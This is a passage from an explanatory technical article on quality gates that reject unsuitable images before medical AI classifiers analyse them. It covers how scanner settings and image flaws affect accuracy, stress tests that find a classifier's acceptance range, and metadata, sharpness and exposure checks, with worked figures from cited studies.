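# Image quality gates for medical image classifiers: how they reject unsuitable images and how to verify that they work

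## Why the way an image is taken affects a classifier, and what a quality gate does

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a photograph of the retina or a CT scan of the chest, and returns a judgement about disease. Hospitals and screening programmes use classifiers to decide who needs a specialist or to assist the doctor who reads the images. Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a particular set of images, but that accuracy may not hold in clinics that use different cameras, scanners and settings, and whose patients blink, move or have cloudy eyes. A quality gate checks each image before the classifier analyses it and either accepts or rejects it. If it rejects the image, staff can take another or send the patient to a human.

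### What a classifier returns

Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The mammography program ProFound AI, for example, scores each breast X-ray examination from 0 to 100. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran the program retrospectively on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme and flagged those that scored 23 or more.

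Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, here 109 of 130 women with cancer, or 83.8%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the program leaves unflagged, here 81.8%. A higher threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. Blum and colleagues chose a threshold of 23 because it gave the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

Both numbers are averages over whatever images went into the test, and a clinic whose images differ may get something else.

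### Same disease, different pixels

Acquisition variability means differences between images caused by how they were taken rather than by disease. Blur from movement or poor focus smears fine detail, so it can hide the tiny dots that are the earliest signs of diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the vessels of the retina. Wrong exposure leaves an image too dark or too bright to show contrast. Noise is random speckle, and in CT it grows as the radiation dose falls. The field of view determines which part of the body the image shows. Images also vary with the scanner model because vendors use different detectors and apply different processing before a radiologist sees the images, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*. CT images also depend on reconstruction, the computation that turns raw X-ray measurements into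 pictures, where a setting called the kernel makes the pictures smoother or sharper.

The clearest evidence comes from reconstruction, because a hospital can reconstruct the same scan in two ways and compare the results. *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) used lung scans from 300 screening participants to test whether a commercial program could tell which scans contained a nodule of the kind that determines a patient's follow-up. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the scans did, and their reading served as the reference standard, the independent judgement against which a study scores a system. The program identified 86 of the 111 (77.5%) when the scans were reconstructed with a medium-soft kernel, but only 35 (31.5%) with a sharp kernel. Specificity changed little, from 87.3% to 91.0%.

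This happened because the program usually got the nodules' type wrong with the sharp kernel, although it located nearly as many of the important nodules with either kernel (87.4% and 82.0%). When its largest nodule matched the radiologists' choice, its label agreed with theirs in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel and in 11 of 62 with the sharp one. In one example, the program labelled a solid nodule as calcified, and calcified nodules do not count towards follow-up. The radiologists themselves used the sharp kernel to measure nodule volume, so its images were not bad.

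Different changes also do different harm. In the preprint *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) found that changing only the kernel moved 8 of 155 nodules (5.2%) across a size boundary that alters the recommended follow-up, while the program's confidence in detecting them stayed the same. Simulated noise lowered confidence, especially for small nodules, but did not change the measurements. Soliman tested only one detector, and the simulated noise was not calibrated to a real scanner, so the pattern is more reliable than the magnitudes.

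Comparisons between makes of scanner are usually harder to interpret, because each machine images different people. In the Swiss data, the threshold of 23 gave a sensitivity of 90.5% on Siemens and on GE machines but 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips figure is based on 35 cancers and has a confidence interval from 47.8% to 80.9%. Still, the Philips scores remained about ten points lower on average after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports much more consistent results for a mammography program tested in the UK, with sensitivities between 76.9% and 79.9% across three makes. Pathologists can compare scanners more directly by scanning the same piece of tissue on several machines. *SCORPION* (2025) presents a dataset of 480 tissue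 samples, each scanned on five scanners, so any differences in a model's output for the same sample come from the scanner.

Some flaws are harmless. In a Chinese diabetic eye screening programme, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, found that mild and moderate loss of clarity made no difference to the classifier. Severe clouding of the eye's transparent tissues lowered sensitivity to 80.95%, compared with 90.61% overall, even after the researchers had excluded 104 eyes with unusable photographs. The effect of a flaw also depends on the model. *Transformer-Based Deep Learning for Population-Scale Retinal Image Screening of Ophthalmic Disorders* reports that changes in brightness and contrast degraded the performance of every model tested, some far more than others.

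An image can therefore be good enough for one use and not for another. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that, for human readers, the quality an image needs depends on the clinical task. For a classifier, it also depends on the particular program. It is therefore more useful to judge an image against the classifier's acceptance range, which is the stated set of acquisition conditions and image properties within which someone has shown how well that classifier performs. An image that a radiologist would readily accept can lie outside this range.

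### One patient, step by step

Without a quality gate, a classifier tends to return a negative result for a poor image. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes NaIA-RD, a system in which one neural network detects disease and another determines whether the photograph is gradable, meaning good enough to assess. The disease network returns a negative when it finds no signs that warrant referral. This can happen because the retina is barely visible, and the result then looks the same as the negative for a healthy eye.

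IDx-DR, a retinal screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, shows how a gate changes the sequence. Innolitics' page *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the decision. A man with diabetes might, for example, come to a primary care clinic that uses the system.

1. Capture. An operator, who may have had only a few hours of training, takes four photographs, two of each eye: one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. The label permits a single camera model, so part of the acceptance range is fixed before the patient sits down.
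2. Gate. The software on a remote server assesses whether the set of photographs is good enough to analyse.
3. Retake. If it is not, the operator gets feedback on quality and tries again, if necessary after widening the man's pupils with drops. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, 64.7% of participants needed no second attempt.
4. Classifier or fallback. If the photographs pass, the classifier looks for retinopathy that is more than mild. If they never pass, the man goes to the fallback, the arrangement for patients whose images the gate finally rejects.
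5. Report. The clinic receives one of three outputs: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient quality. A positive means referral to an eye specialist and a negative means another test at a later date. For a patient without a result, the label calls for an immediate retest or a referral.

According to the label, the reason for that last instruction is that failure to produce a result even with widened pupils may be a sign of sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. AEYE-DS, a later retinal system, has the same three outputs, according to Innolitics' record.

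In radiology, the retake has to happen while the patient is still in the building. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has published a proposed use case in which a patient with a metal hip comes for an abdominal CT and the technologist does not know about the implant. In an ordinary scan, the metal causes streaks across the pelvis that hide the bladder and bowel. In the proposal, an algorithm detects the implant on the scout image, the quick preview taken before the full scan, and alerts the technologist, who then scans the pelvis with a protocol that suppresses the streaks.

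### The gate's own errors

A gate is also a classifier, sorting images instead of patients, and it can make errors. Each image is inside or outside the acceptance range, and the gate accepts or rejects it, which gives four cases. The counts in the table are calculated from figures in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) for 686 eyes at a health centre in Punjab. The table uses human graders' verdicts of "gradable" and "ungradable" as proxies for inside and outside the range.

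| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the acceptance range** | Correct acceptance: 636 eyes | False rejection: 0 eyes |
| **Outside the acceptance range** | False acceptance: 46 eyes | Correct rejection: 4 eyes |

Coverage is the share of images or patients that the gate accepts, here 682 of 686 eyes, or 99.4%. The rejection rate is the share it rejects, here 0.6%. A false acceptance is an accepted image that falls outside the range, and a false rejection is a rejected image that falls inside it.

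A gate can have high coverage and still miss most unsuitable images. This one accepted every eye that the graders could read, but it also accepted 46 of the 50 eyes that they found ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. A gate that accepted every image would have agreed with the graders on 636 eyes; this one agreed with them on 640. Duggal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 for image quality, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect, but the counts in the table give about 0.14. The 46 false acceptances are 6.7% of the eyes the gate accepted and 92% of the eyes it should have rejected.

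Human gradability is only a stand-in for the acceptance range, because experts may be able to grade images that the classifier can't, and the reverse. *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that an automatic quality check refused 20 of 327 patients (6.1%) whose photographs human experts had managed to grade. These were false rejections only if the classifier would have graded the photographs correctly, which can't be inferred from the experts' success. *CLAIRE-DSA* (2025) comes closer to the right test. It scores a filter for the X-ray sequences that guide stroke treatment by whether a second program could then outline the relevant structures. On that measure, the filter's sensitivity was 62%, and it rejected some images that the second program would have handled correctly.

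### What only a gate does

Developers and hospitals have other ways to deal with acquisition variability, and most will use several together.

- Broader training data expose the model to more scanners and conditions, so that it learns to ignore them. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) nevertheless found scanner bias in large, broadly trained models and had to add a special training step to reduce it.
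- Image correction adjusts the image, or the model's internal representation of it, towards the conditions that the model knows. One such method, from Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, cut the average distance between two scanners' representations of the same tissue by 16.3–38.5%, so most of the gap remained.
- Standardised protocols make sites acquire images in the same way, which they are far from doing: in a worldwide survey of lung screening, *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening* found widely varying kernels and slices from 0.625 to 1.50 mm thick.

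All three approaches aim to make the classifier's result more reliable, but they still deliver a result for every image, even when they have failed on it. Only a gate withholds the result when an image doesn't meet its criteria. Blum and colleagues raise the possibility of withdrawing the AI from certain mammography devices, which would in effect be a very simple gate with the scanner model as its only criterion.

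When a gate rejects an image, the patient goes without the answer they came for. A gate is therefore justified only if the classifier performs as well on accepted images as its developer promised, and if rejected patients are no worse off than they would have been without the gate. Published accuracy figures often cover only accepted images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia, excluded ungradable images from its accuracy analysis. This is common practice, but the resulting figures provide no information about the patients whose images were excluded.

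Accepted-image sensitivity, the share of diseased patients flagged among those the gate accepted, can differ from whole-pathway sensitivity, the share of all diseased patients the programme finds. In an invented example, 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have the disease. The gate accepts 900 people, 80 of them diseased, and the classifier flags 72 of the 80, so accepted-image sensitivity is 90%. The gate rejects the other 100 people, 20 of them diseased. If all 20 reach an eye clinic and get a diagnosis, the programme finds 92 of its 100 cases, and its whole-pathway sensitivity is 92%. If only 5 of them get there, it finds 77. Without the gate, the programme would have found 82 if the classifier had flagged half of those 20 from their poor photographs.

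## Finding the range of images the classifier can handle

Before building a gate, the developer has to find out which images make the classifier fail. The usual method is a stress test. The developer takes images with a known diagnosis, changes one acquisition variable in steps, runs the classifier at each step, and plots sensitivity and specificity against the variable. The acceptance range ends where either curve drops below the performance the clinic needs. The developer should set that requirement before seeing the curves, to avoid choosing one just because the product meets it.

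### Listing the variables and their hazards

Many things can differ between clinics. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 mammography machines across the UK from the metadata in their image files, which use DICOM, the standard format for medical images. They found seven models of machine, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software and several image-processing settings. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose. Those below 100% all worked without the anti-scatter grid, which normally blocks stray X-rays, and corrected for its absence in software, so dose, grid and processing changed together.

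Other variables change from patient to patient. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven parameters, including tube voltage, X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness.

The developer writes a hazard next to each variable, meaning what could happen to a patient if that variable changes. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that an AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. The hazard in that case is needless recalls. Mackenzie and colleagues put the rise at about fourfold and add that the change in the images was hardly visible.

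In the study by Mao and colleagues, the danger of using the sharp CT kernel is that patients may miss needed follow-up. In 58 of the 76 scans that the program wrongly cleared, it had detected the important nodule but mislabelled it as calcified. A developer who counted only detected nodules would have seen almost nothing wrong, so the stress test has to score the output used to decide the patient's care.

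### Producing the test images

The most direct test is to scan the same object under different settings. Doctors can't justify giving patients repeated doses of radiation for this, so researchers often use a phantom, an artificial body part. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* describes scans of a model chest containing artificial nodules 3 to 12 mm across. The researchers scanned it three times at each of six combinations of tube voltage and current. The repeat scans also show how much the result varies when the settings stay the same. The weakness of this phantom is that spheres in foam and resin imitate diseased lung poorly.

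With CT, a second route is to reconstruct the same raw data in many ways. *Are quantitative features of lung nodules reproducible at different CT acquisition* used raw data from 23 chest examinations and varied the dose (100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the lower ones simulated), the kernel (ten types) and the slice thickness (eight values from 0.6 to 5 mm). This method uses real patients and nodules without exposing the patients to extra radiation.

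The third route is to degrade the finished image in software. This needs no scanner or raw data, but each alteration has to represent a real cause of image degradation. For abdominal CT, *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) uses blur to represent differences in scanner sharpness, random noise to represent detector noise, and shrinking then enlarging an image to represent a mismatch in resolution.

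All these methods compare images of the same subject, so differences between patients are not confused with differences between machines. *REFORM-3D* (2026), a framework for testing models that read 3D scans, likewise bases its main claims on variants of one scan, such as a CT resampled to slice spacings of 1, 3 and 5 mm. It treats comparisons between different scans only as supporting observations.

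### Where the curves cross the limit

The scaphoid is a small wrist bone whose fractures can be subtle on an X-ray. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier for these fractures on 640 radiographs, 295 with a fracture and 345 without, and on more than 40 altered versions of the set. On the unaltered images, the classifier's sensitivity was 91.2% and its specificity was 92.8%.

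The table shows how a developer could find the limit of the range for five of the alterations, using an invented requirement that sensitivity and specificity both be at least 85%. Each cell gives the setting, then sensitivity and specificity. The specificities are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Lin and colleagues report.

| Alteration | Last step that meets 85% | First step that fails | Strongest step |
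|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (width of the blur) | 0.5: 90.2% / 90.4% | 1.0: 90.8% / 78.6% | 3.0: 84.1% / 61.7% |
| Grey noise (standard deviation) | 3: 87.8% / 86.1% | 4: 87.8% / 81.2% | 6: 88.1% / 68.1% |
| Shrinking (image width in pixels) | 1000: 87.1% / 86.4% | 800: 88.5% / 82.3% | 400: 91.5% / 55.1% |
| JPEG compression (strength) | 10: 88.5% / 93.9% | 30: 84.4% / 93.3% | 90: 91.2% / 64.1% |
| Local contrast enhancement (clip limit) | none | 1: 83.1% / 93.6% | 5: 53.9% / 96.8% |

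Accuracy alone would have hidden most of the differences in how image distortions affect the classifier's errors. At their strongest settings, grey noise and contrast enhancement leave nearly the same accuracy, 77.3% and 77.0%. But the classifier misses 35 fractures and raises 110 false alarms with the noise, compared with 136 missed fractures and 11 false alarms with the enhancement.

Sensitivity alone is also misleading, because a classifier that flagged every wrist as fractured would have 100% sensitivity. Lin and colleagues call the model clinically robust at detecting fractures because it usually maintained its recall, their word for sensitivity. But on the most heavily shrunken images, it maintained its sensitivity while flagging 155 of the 345 normal wrists.

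The curves don't always fall steadily either. Under JPEG compression, sensitivity falls to 81.7% at strengths 50 and 70, then rises back to 91.2% at strength 90, where specificity has dropped sharply. A developer who tested only the mildest and strongest settings and looked only at sensitivity would have concluded that the whole range was safe. Readers of the article are likely to make a similar mistake, because its text reports more than 81% accuracy after a 90% reduction in file size, while its results give 76.6% at strength 90.

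Uncertainty in the test results also makes the limit uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 87.8% sensitivity at the third noise step extends down to about 84%, so a cautious developer would want to test on more fractures or set a stricter limit.

It would be convenient to replace the separate curves with one image-quality score. Lin and colleagues pooled 18,560 altered images and found a strong linear relation between accuracy and two standard scores that measure how closely an altered image matches its original. They left out the contrast-enhanced images, however, and averaged over the other kinds of damage. Individually the kinds differ: moderate blur and mild coloured noise get almost the same scores, but accuracy is 84.2% with the blur and 90.9% with the noise. These scores also require the undamaged original, which a clinic never has. (Scores that work on a single image belong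 to the building of the gate.)

These limits apply to one network tested on images from one hospital system. Lin and colleagues also added the blur to cropped images of the bone rather than imaging a moving wrist, so their results don't show how much movement the classifier tolerates.

### Dose, slice thickness and kernel in lung CT

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) proposes a stress test that a hospital could run itself without access to raw scanner data. The March pilot ran a freely available detector on 21 public chest scans with 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. Soliman simulated lower doses by adding noise in inverse proportion to the square root of the remaining dose, and thicker slices by averaging neighbouring ones.

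On the original images, the detector found 57 nodules (45.2%). It found 53 at half the dose, 52 at a quarter of the dose, 52 with 3 mm slices and 33 (26.2%) with 5 mm slices. The drop at 5 mm persisted at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A plausible explanation is that the random noise from a lower dose raises and lowers pixel values equally, which preserves a nodule's shape, while thick slices average a small nodule with the air-filled lung above and below it.

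Soliman's study demonstrates the procedure, but its results can't be used to set limits for a gate. The detector missed more than half of the nodules on unaltered scans, so it would fail any sensible requirement before the stress test begins. In one scan it missed all ten nodules under all five conditions. It found four or five fewer nodules at reduced dose, and Soliman didn't report false detections. The abstract also describes a "25% dose reduction", but the methods describe 25% of the original dose, so a limit copied from the abstract would be three times the dose actually tested.

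Mao and colleagues tested a different program and found no significant loss of sensitivity when slice thickness increased from 1 mm (77.5%) to 2 mm (74.8%). They didn't test thicker slices. The two results can't be combined to place the limit somewhere between 3 and 5 mm, because they come from different programs performing different tasks.

The June preprint by Soliman separates the effect of noise from that of the kernel, using the same kind of detector. The first part used real pairs of images that differed only in kernel, and the second used about 180 scans in which a simulation changed one variable at a time. The kernel changed the measured diameter by only 0.27 mm on average, but even small changes can matter because follow-up depends on whether a nodule exceeds 6 or 8 mm. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm crossed one of those boundaries (95% confidence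 interval 6% to 19%), which would have given some patients too much follow-up and others too little. No nodule above 10 mm crossed a boundary.

Noise lowered the detector's confidence mainly for nodules under 6 mm, but misses remained rare. The lower confidence is therefore an early warning of reduced sensitivity rather than a measured loss.

A developer of such a program therefore needs separate curves for finding nodules and for measuring them, each broken down by nodule size. A curve averaged over all nodules could stay above the requirement even if the program failed on the small ones, which are the hardest to find and the most sensitive to a change in measured size.

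### What the file header leaves out

Headers don't record every relevant setting, so a developer can't define the whole acceptance range with header fields alone. Soliman tested the header tag that names the CT kernel. In scans of a phantom, the tag was "STANDARD" for two reconstruction methods that produce visibly different textures. Four simple pixel statistics, including noise level and sharpness, separated the two methods with an AUC of up to 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real scans with different kernels, the AUC was about 0.95.

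The preprint's title calls these effects "invisible to DICOM metadata", a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The phantom images used the same kernel but different reconstruction methods, so identical kernel tags were to be expected, and Soliman didn't check whether other header fields would have revealed the difference. For MRI, *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) argues that routine metadata contain much of the information that governs how an image looks. The mammography audit also relied entirely on headers, although each manufacturer kept its processing settings in a different place and one Hologic field held up to 145 entries.

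Headers are a good starting point for the device list, but a developer should use pixel measurements to check that images with the same header values are similar in ways that matter for the classifier's output.

The preprint also examined whether a range established on one make of scanner would apply to another. Across four manufacturers, switching from a soft to a sharp kernel shifted the detector's internal representation of a nodule in nearly the same direction. Soliman concludes that a hospital need not derive the range from scratch for each fleet of scanners. That conclusion is premature, because a similar shift doesn't show that the detector makes equally many errors on each make. In the Swiss mammography data, one make of machine did much worse than the other two.

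### Why simulated damage can mislead

The same preprint directly compares simulated and real changes. The simulated kernel changed the measured diameter by about 1 mm, roughly four times as much as the real kernel did, but it changed the fine texture of the image only about an eighth as much. A limit based on the simulation would therefore have been too strict for size measurement and too lax for anything that depends on texture. The program in the study by Mao and colleagues failed with a real sharp kernel when sorting nodules into types, a step that relies partly on texture. A simulation of this sort might well have missed that failure.

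One problem is that simulations omit some features of real scans. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) states that its noise model leaves out how noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels on a particular scanner, along with reconstruction effects, patient movement and several common artefacts. Noise from a real low-dose scan has a pattern, often with streaks, and a classifier might mistake that pattern for anatomy more easily than it would random speckle.

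Emergency staff sometimes share X-rays as screenshots, so Lin and colleagues made a small comparison between real screenshots and original files shrunk to similar sizes to simulate them. Accuracy was 81.7% on files shrunk to a width of 600 pixels, 78.1% on screenshots of the same width from one viewing program, and 82.8% on slightly smaller screenshots from another. Even for something as simple as a screenshot, the simulation overestimated accuracy for one program and slightly underestimated it for the other.

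Some evidence from outside medicine points the other way. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between performance on artificially damaged images and performance on real driving scenes in bad conditions, and concludes that researchers needn't collect real images of those conditions. Such a correlation helps in picking the sturdier of two models. But it doesn't show that a given amount of artificial damage causes as many errors as the real thing, and a gate's limit depends on that number. It is sensible to use simulation to find out which variables matter and roughly where performance starts to drop, and then to set the limits with real scans or reconstructions around those points.

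### Good to look at, and still out of range

Asking experienced readers which images are acceptable is no substitute for testing the classifier, because readers and classifiers don't depend on the same features. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) applied nine levels of blur, from none to severe, to 720 mammography examinations. Ten radiologists each read every examination once, at a randomly chosen level, and neural networks read every examination at all nine levels.

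Blur hindered both radiologists and networks in assessing microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer. With soft tissue lesions such as masses, it did not affect the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from other cases. The networks had been using fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists found most suspicious. A slightly blurred mammogram can therefore be clear enough for a radiologist to assess a mass but unsuitable for the network.

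Processing that makes images easier for people to interpret can also reduce a classifier's performance. For example, even the mildest setting of local contrast enhancement cut the scaphoid classifier's sensitivity on X-rays from 91.2% to 83.1%. Enhancement can sometimes make an image less useful to both people and classifiers. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* points out that an enhanced image can look attractive and score well on numerical measures while failing to show a small lesion.

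A classifier can also handle images that look poor to people. In the March pilot, the detector missed at most five nodules because of noise that any reader would notice, but 24 because of thick slices, which average the noise away and look smoother. In the Chinese eye-screening programme described earlier, the classifier showed no loss of performance on mildly and moderately unclear photographs. A gate that followed human preferences would have turned some of those patients away unnecessarily.

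A classifier's acceptance range can also change with its training data. When Makino and colleagues trained the networks on blurred mammograms, blur no longer reduced their ability to separate soft tissue cancers from other cases. An acceptance range therefore applies to only one version of a classifier and must be measured again after retraining.

### Combinations, thresholds and the final limits

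Varying one setting at a time shows which one harms the classifier's performance, but clinics change several at once. A scan can be just within the limits for both dose and kernel and still be too degraded for the classifier, because a sharp kernel amplifies the noise from a low dose. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* combined the two settings in a manageable design. It took raw data from 100 lung screening scans, added noise to simulate 25% and 10% of the original dose, and reconstructed all three dose levels with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel, which gave nine versions of each scan.

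Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since four doses, ten kernels and eight slice thicknesses already make 320 versions of each scan. The developer therefore has to prioritize, starting with pairs from the hazard list that plausibly reinforce each other, followed by combinations that hospitals use, such as the low-dose Siemens technique that also removes the grid. The corners of the proposed range, where an image is at the limit on several variables at once, need particular attention.

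A setting at which the classifier fails can sometimes be kept by changing the threshold, if the classifier still ranks patients well and only its scores have shifted. After the upgrade that tripled recalls, de Vries and colleagues calculated that with a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 cancers found at screening (91.4%). When Blum and colleagues lowered the threshold for the Philips machine from 23 to 16, sensitivity rose from 65.7% to 77.1%, but they still judged the performance poor. They also chose and tested the new threshold on the same examinations, which tends to overstate performance. A developer who changes the threshold for a device should confirm it on new images before adding the device to the list.

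### A claim that someone can test

This work should produce a claim that a hospital or an assessor could prove wrong. "Works on good-quality chest CT" doesn't qualify, because the developer can blame any failure on scan quality. An invented claim for a lung screening classifier might read as follows.

> Version 3.2, at its fixed threshold, flags at least 75% of scans that contain a nodule needing follow-up and leaves at least 85% of other scans unflagged. This applies to adults aged 50 to 74 having their first low-dose screening scan, on scanner models A and B with the listed software versions, with slices of 1 to 2 mm, the medium-soft kernel and at least half the standard dose. The reference standard is the consensus of two radiologists. For each scanner model separately, the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals must meet these percentages.

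Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 75% makes the claim much harder to meet. The program tested by Mao and colleagues reached 77.5% with the medium-soft kernel, but on only 111 scans with an important nodule, so the interval extends down to about 69%. A developer who expects to measure 80% needs nearly 300 such scans to support a claim of 75%. Because the claim covers each scanner model separately, models A and B each need that many, and good results on one can't hide failure on the other.

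The test scans must also cover the whole claimed range. If nearly all of them have 1 mm slices at full dose, the study provides little support for 2 mm slices at half dose, however many patients it includes. The developer can either test more scans near the limits or narrow the limits to what the scans cover. Because the claim is limited to specific scanner software, images taken after an upgrade fall outside the acceptance range until someone repeats the test.

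## Building the gate: rules, learned quality scores and detectors of unfamiliar images

Once a claim states its limits, the developer has to build a gate that enforces them. The gate can check some limits directly, such as scanner model and slice thickness, because the image file records them. Other problems, such as patient movement or a shadow over half the retina, aren't recorded in the file, so the gate has to detect them from the image itself. Developers use five kinds of check: fixed rules on metadata and format, measurements of the pixels, models trained on human quality labels, detectors of images unlike the training images, and the classifier's own confidence.

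Fixed rules enforce the acceptance range directly. Pixel measurements and quality models estimate whether an image is legible, detectors of unfamiliar images estimate whether it resembles the training images, and confidence scores estimate whether a prediction is likely to be wrong. Because these checks measure different things, an image can pass one and fail another.

### One X-ray, three answers

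Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays of patients without medical devices. They then tested whether various scores could pick out X-rays of patients with pacemakers.

If one of these X-rays is sharp and well exposed, a quality check should accept it, even though it is unfamiliar to the classifier because no training image contained a pacemaker. The prediction may still be right, since fluid usually collects at the bottom of the lung and a pacemaker usually sits below the collarbone. The classifier's confidence barely separated X-rays with pacemakers from those without, with an AUC of 0.58.

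Other images give other combinations. The entries below are illustrative.

| Image | Legible? | Familiar? | Prediction likely wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp chest X-ray with a pacemaker, none in the training set | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Badly blurred retinal photograph, many like it in the training set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear retinal photograph of borderline disease | Yes | Yes | Quite possibly |

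A gate has to decide whether an image lies inside the acceptance range, and all three questions are only proxies for that. To choose between candidate checks, the developer can run each one on the stress-test images and keep those whose rejections rise along with the classifier's errors.

### Rules on metadata and format

For the invented lung screening claim, the rules could run in this order:

1. Read the scanner model and software version from the header, and reject the scan unless both are on the list.
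2. Reject it unless the header describes a chest CT with slices of 1 to 2 mm, a listed kernel and at least half the standard dose.
3. Read the position of every slice, put the slices in order, and reject the scan if any are missing or if they don't cover the lungs.
4. Reject it if any field that these rules need is empty.

The third rule needs a calculation because a header can describe the planned scan rather than the images in the file. If the slices lie at 0, 1.5, 3.0, 6.0 and 7.5 mm, the 3 mm gap between the third and fourth shows that a slice is missing, even though the thickness field correctly reads 1.5 mm.

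Ordinary photographs carry less metadata, so the rules apply to the file itself. For clinical photographs of faces, *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) describes six checks. They exclude, among others, photographs that are under 300 pixels on the shorter side, have almost no colour, have text laid over them or contain no face that a program can find. Four faster checks run on every photograph, and two slower ones that need a neural network run only on those that pass.

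A small model can also check the view when the header doesn't record it reliably. Yuen, Ran and colleagues (2021) built one that assesses both gradability and field of view before any diagnosis, described in *Deep-Learning-Based Pre-Diagnosis Assessment Module for Retinal Photographs*. Rejecting pictures that aren't of the retina may be easier. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that this task may not need deep learning, since medical cameras produce images with little variation in viewpoint and lighting.

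Rules are exact and need little computation, and staff can understand why an image failed. They miss movement, poor positioning and every other fault that isn't recorded in the file, and they are unreliable when the header is wrong.

### Measuring sharpness and exposure

A common measure of focus is the variance of the Laplacian. The Laplacian compares each pixel with its four neighbours:

L = left + right + above + below − 4 × centre

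L is near zero on a smooth surface, but at a sharp edge it is strongly positive on one side and strongly negative on the other. The program computes the variance of L across all pixels and rejects the image if the variance is below a limit.

The table shows this calculation for a small patch whose rows are all the same, so L reduces to left + right − 2 × centre. In the blurred version, each pixel is replaced by the average of itself and its two horizontal neighbours.

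| Pixel values in each row | L for the four inner pixels | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge: 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 150, −150, 0 | 11,250 |
| Blurred edge: 50, 50, 100, 150, 200, 200 | 50, 0, 0, −50 | 1,250 |
| Blurred edge with noise of ±20: 70, 30, 120, 130, 220, 180 | 130, −80, 80, −130 | 11,650 |

Blur cuts the variance to a ninth. Adding noise then raises the variance above that of the sharp edge, so a gate that uses only this check would accept a blurred, noisy image. The gate can also reject a well-focused image of something smooth, such as pale skin.

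Limits therefore don't carry over from one kind of image to another. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which assembles medical images for training AI models, excludes images with a variance below 60. The blurred edge above would easily pass that limit. A developer has to set the limit using images of the same body part, resized to the same dimensions.

The usual measure of exposure is the clipped-pixel fraction, the share of pixels at the lowest or highest value the file can store (0 and 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image). If 5 pixels in a patch of 16 have the value 255 and none have the value 0, the fraction is 5/16, or 31%. Any detail among those five pixels is lost because they were all stored as the same white.

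The program has to ignore the background first. A round retinal view that exactly fills a square photograph leaves about 21% of the pixels black, so a 5% limit on black pixels across the whole picture would reject every photograph from that camera. A very loose limit rejects too few images. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes a gate for chest X-rays with a rule that passes any image whose pixel values span more than 1 grey level out of 255 or have a standard deviation above 0.5. This rule rejects only images that are practically blank.

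### Models trained on human judgements of quality

Because blur, shadow and bad framing interact in ways that are hard to express as fixed limits, many developers train a network to predict the quality labels that human graders gave to several thousand images. The gate then rejects an image when the predicted probability of poor quality exceeds a threshold.

The labels depend on a definition that someone chose. *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders* uses four criteria for retinal photographs: focus, field, brightness and artefacts. A photograph that fails two of them still counts as "good". A gate trained on such labels could accept a dim, poorly focused photograph, whatever the disease classifier makes of it. (Graders also disagree with each other, which matters when testing the gate.)

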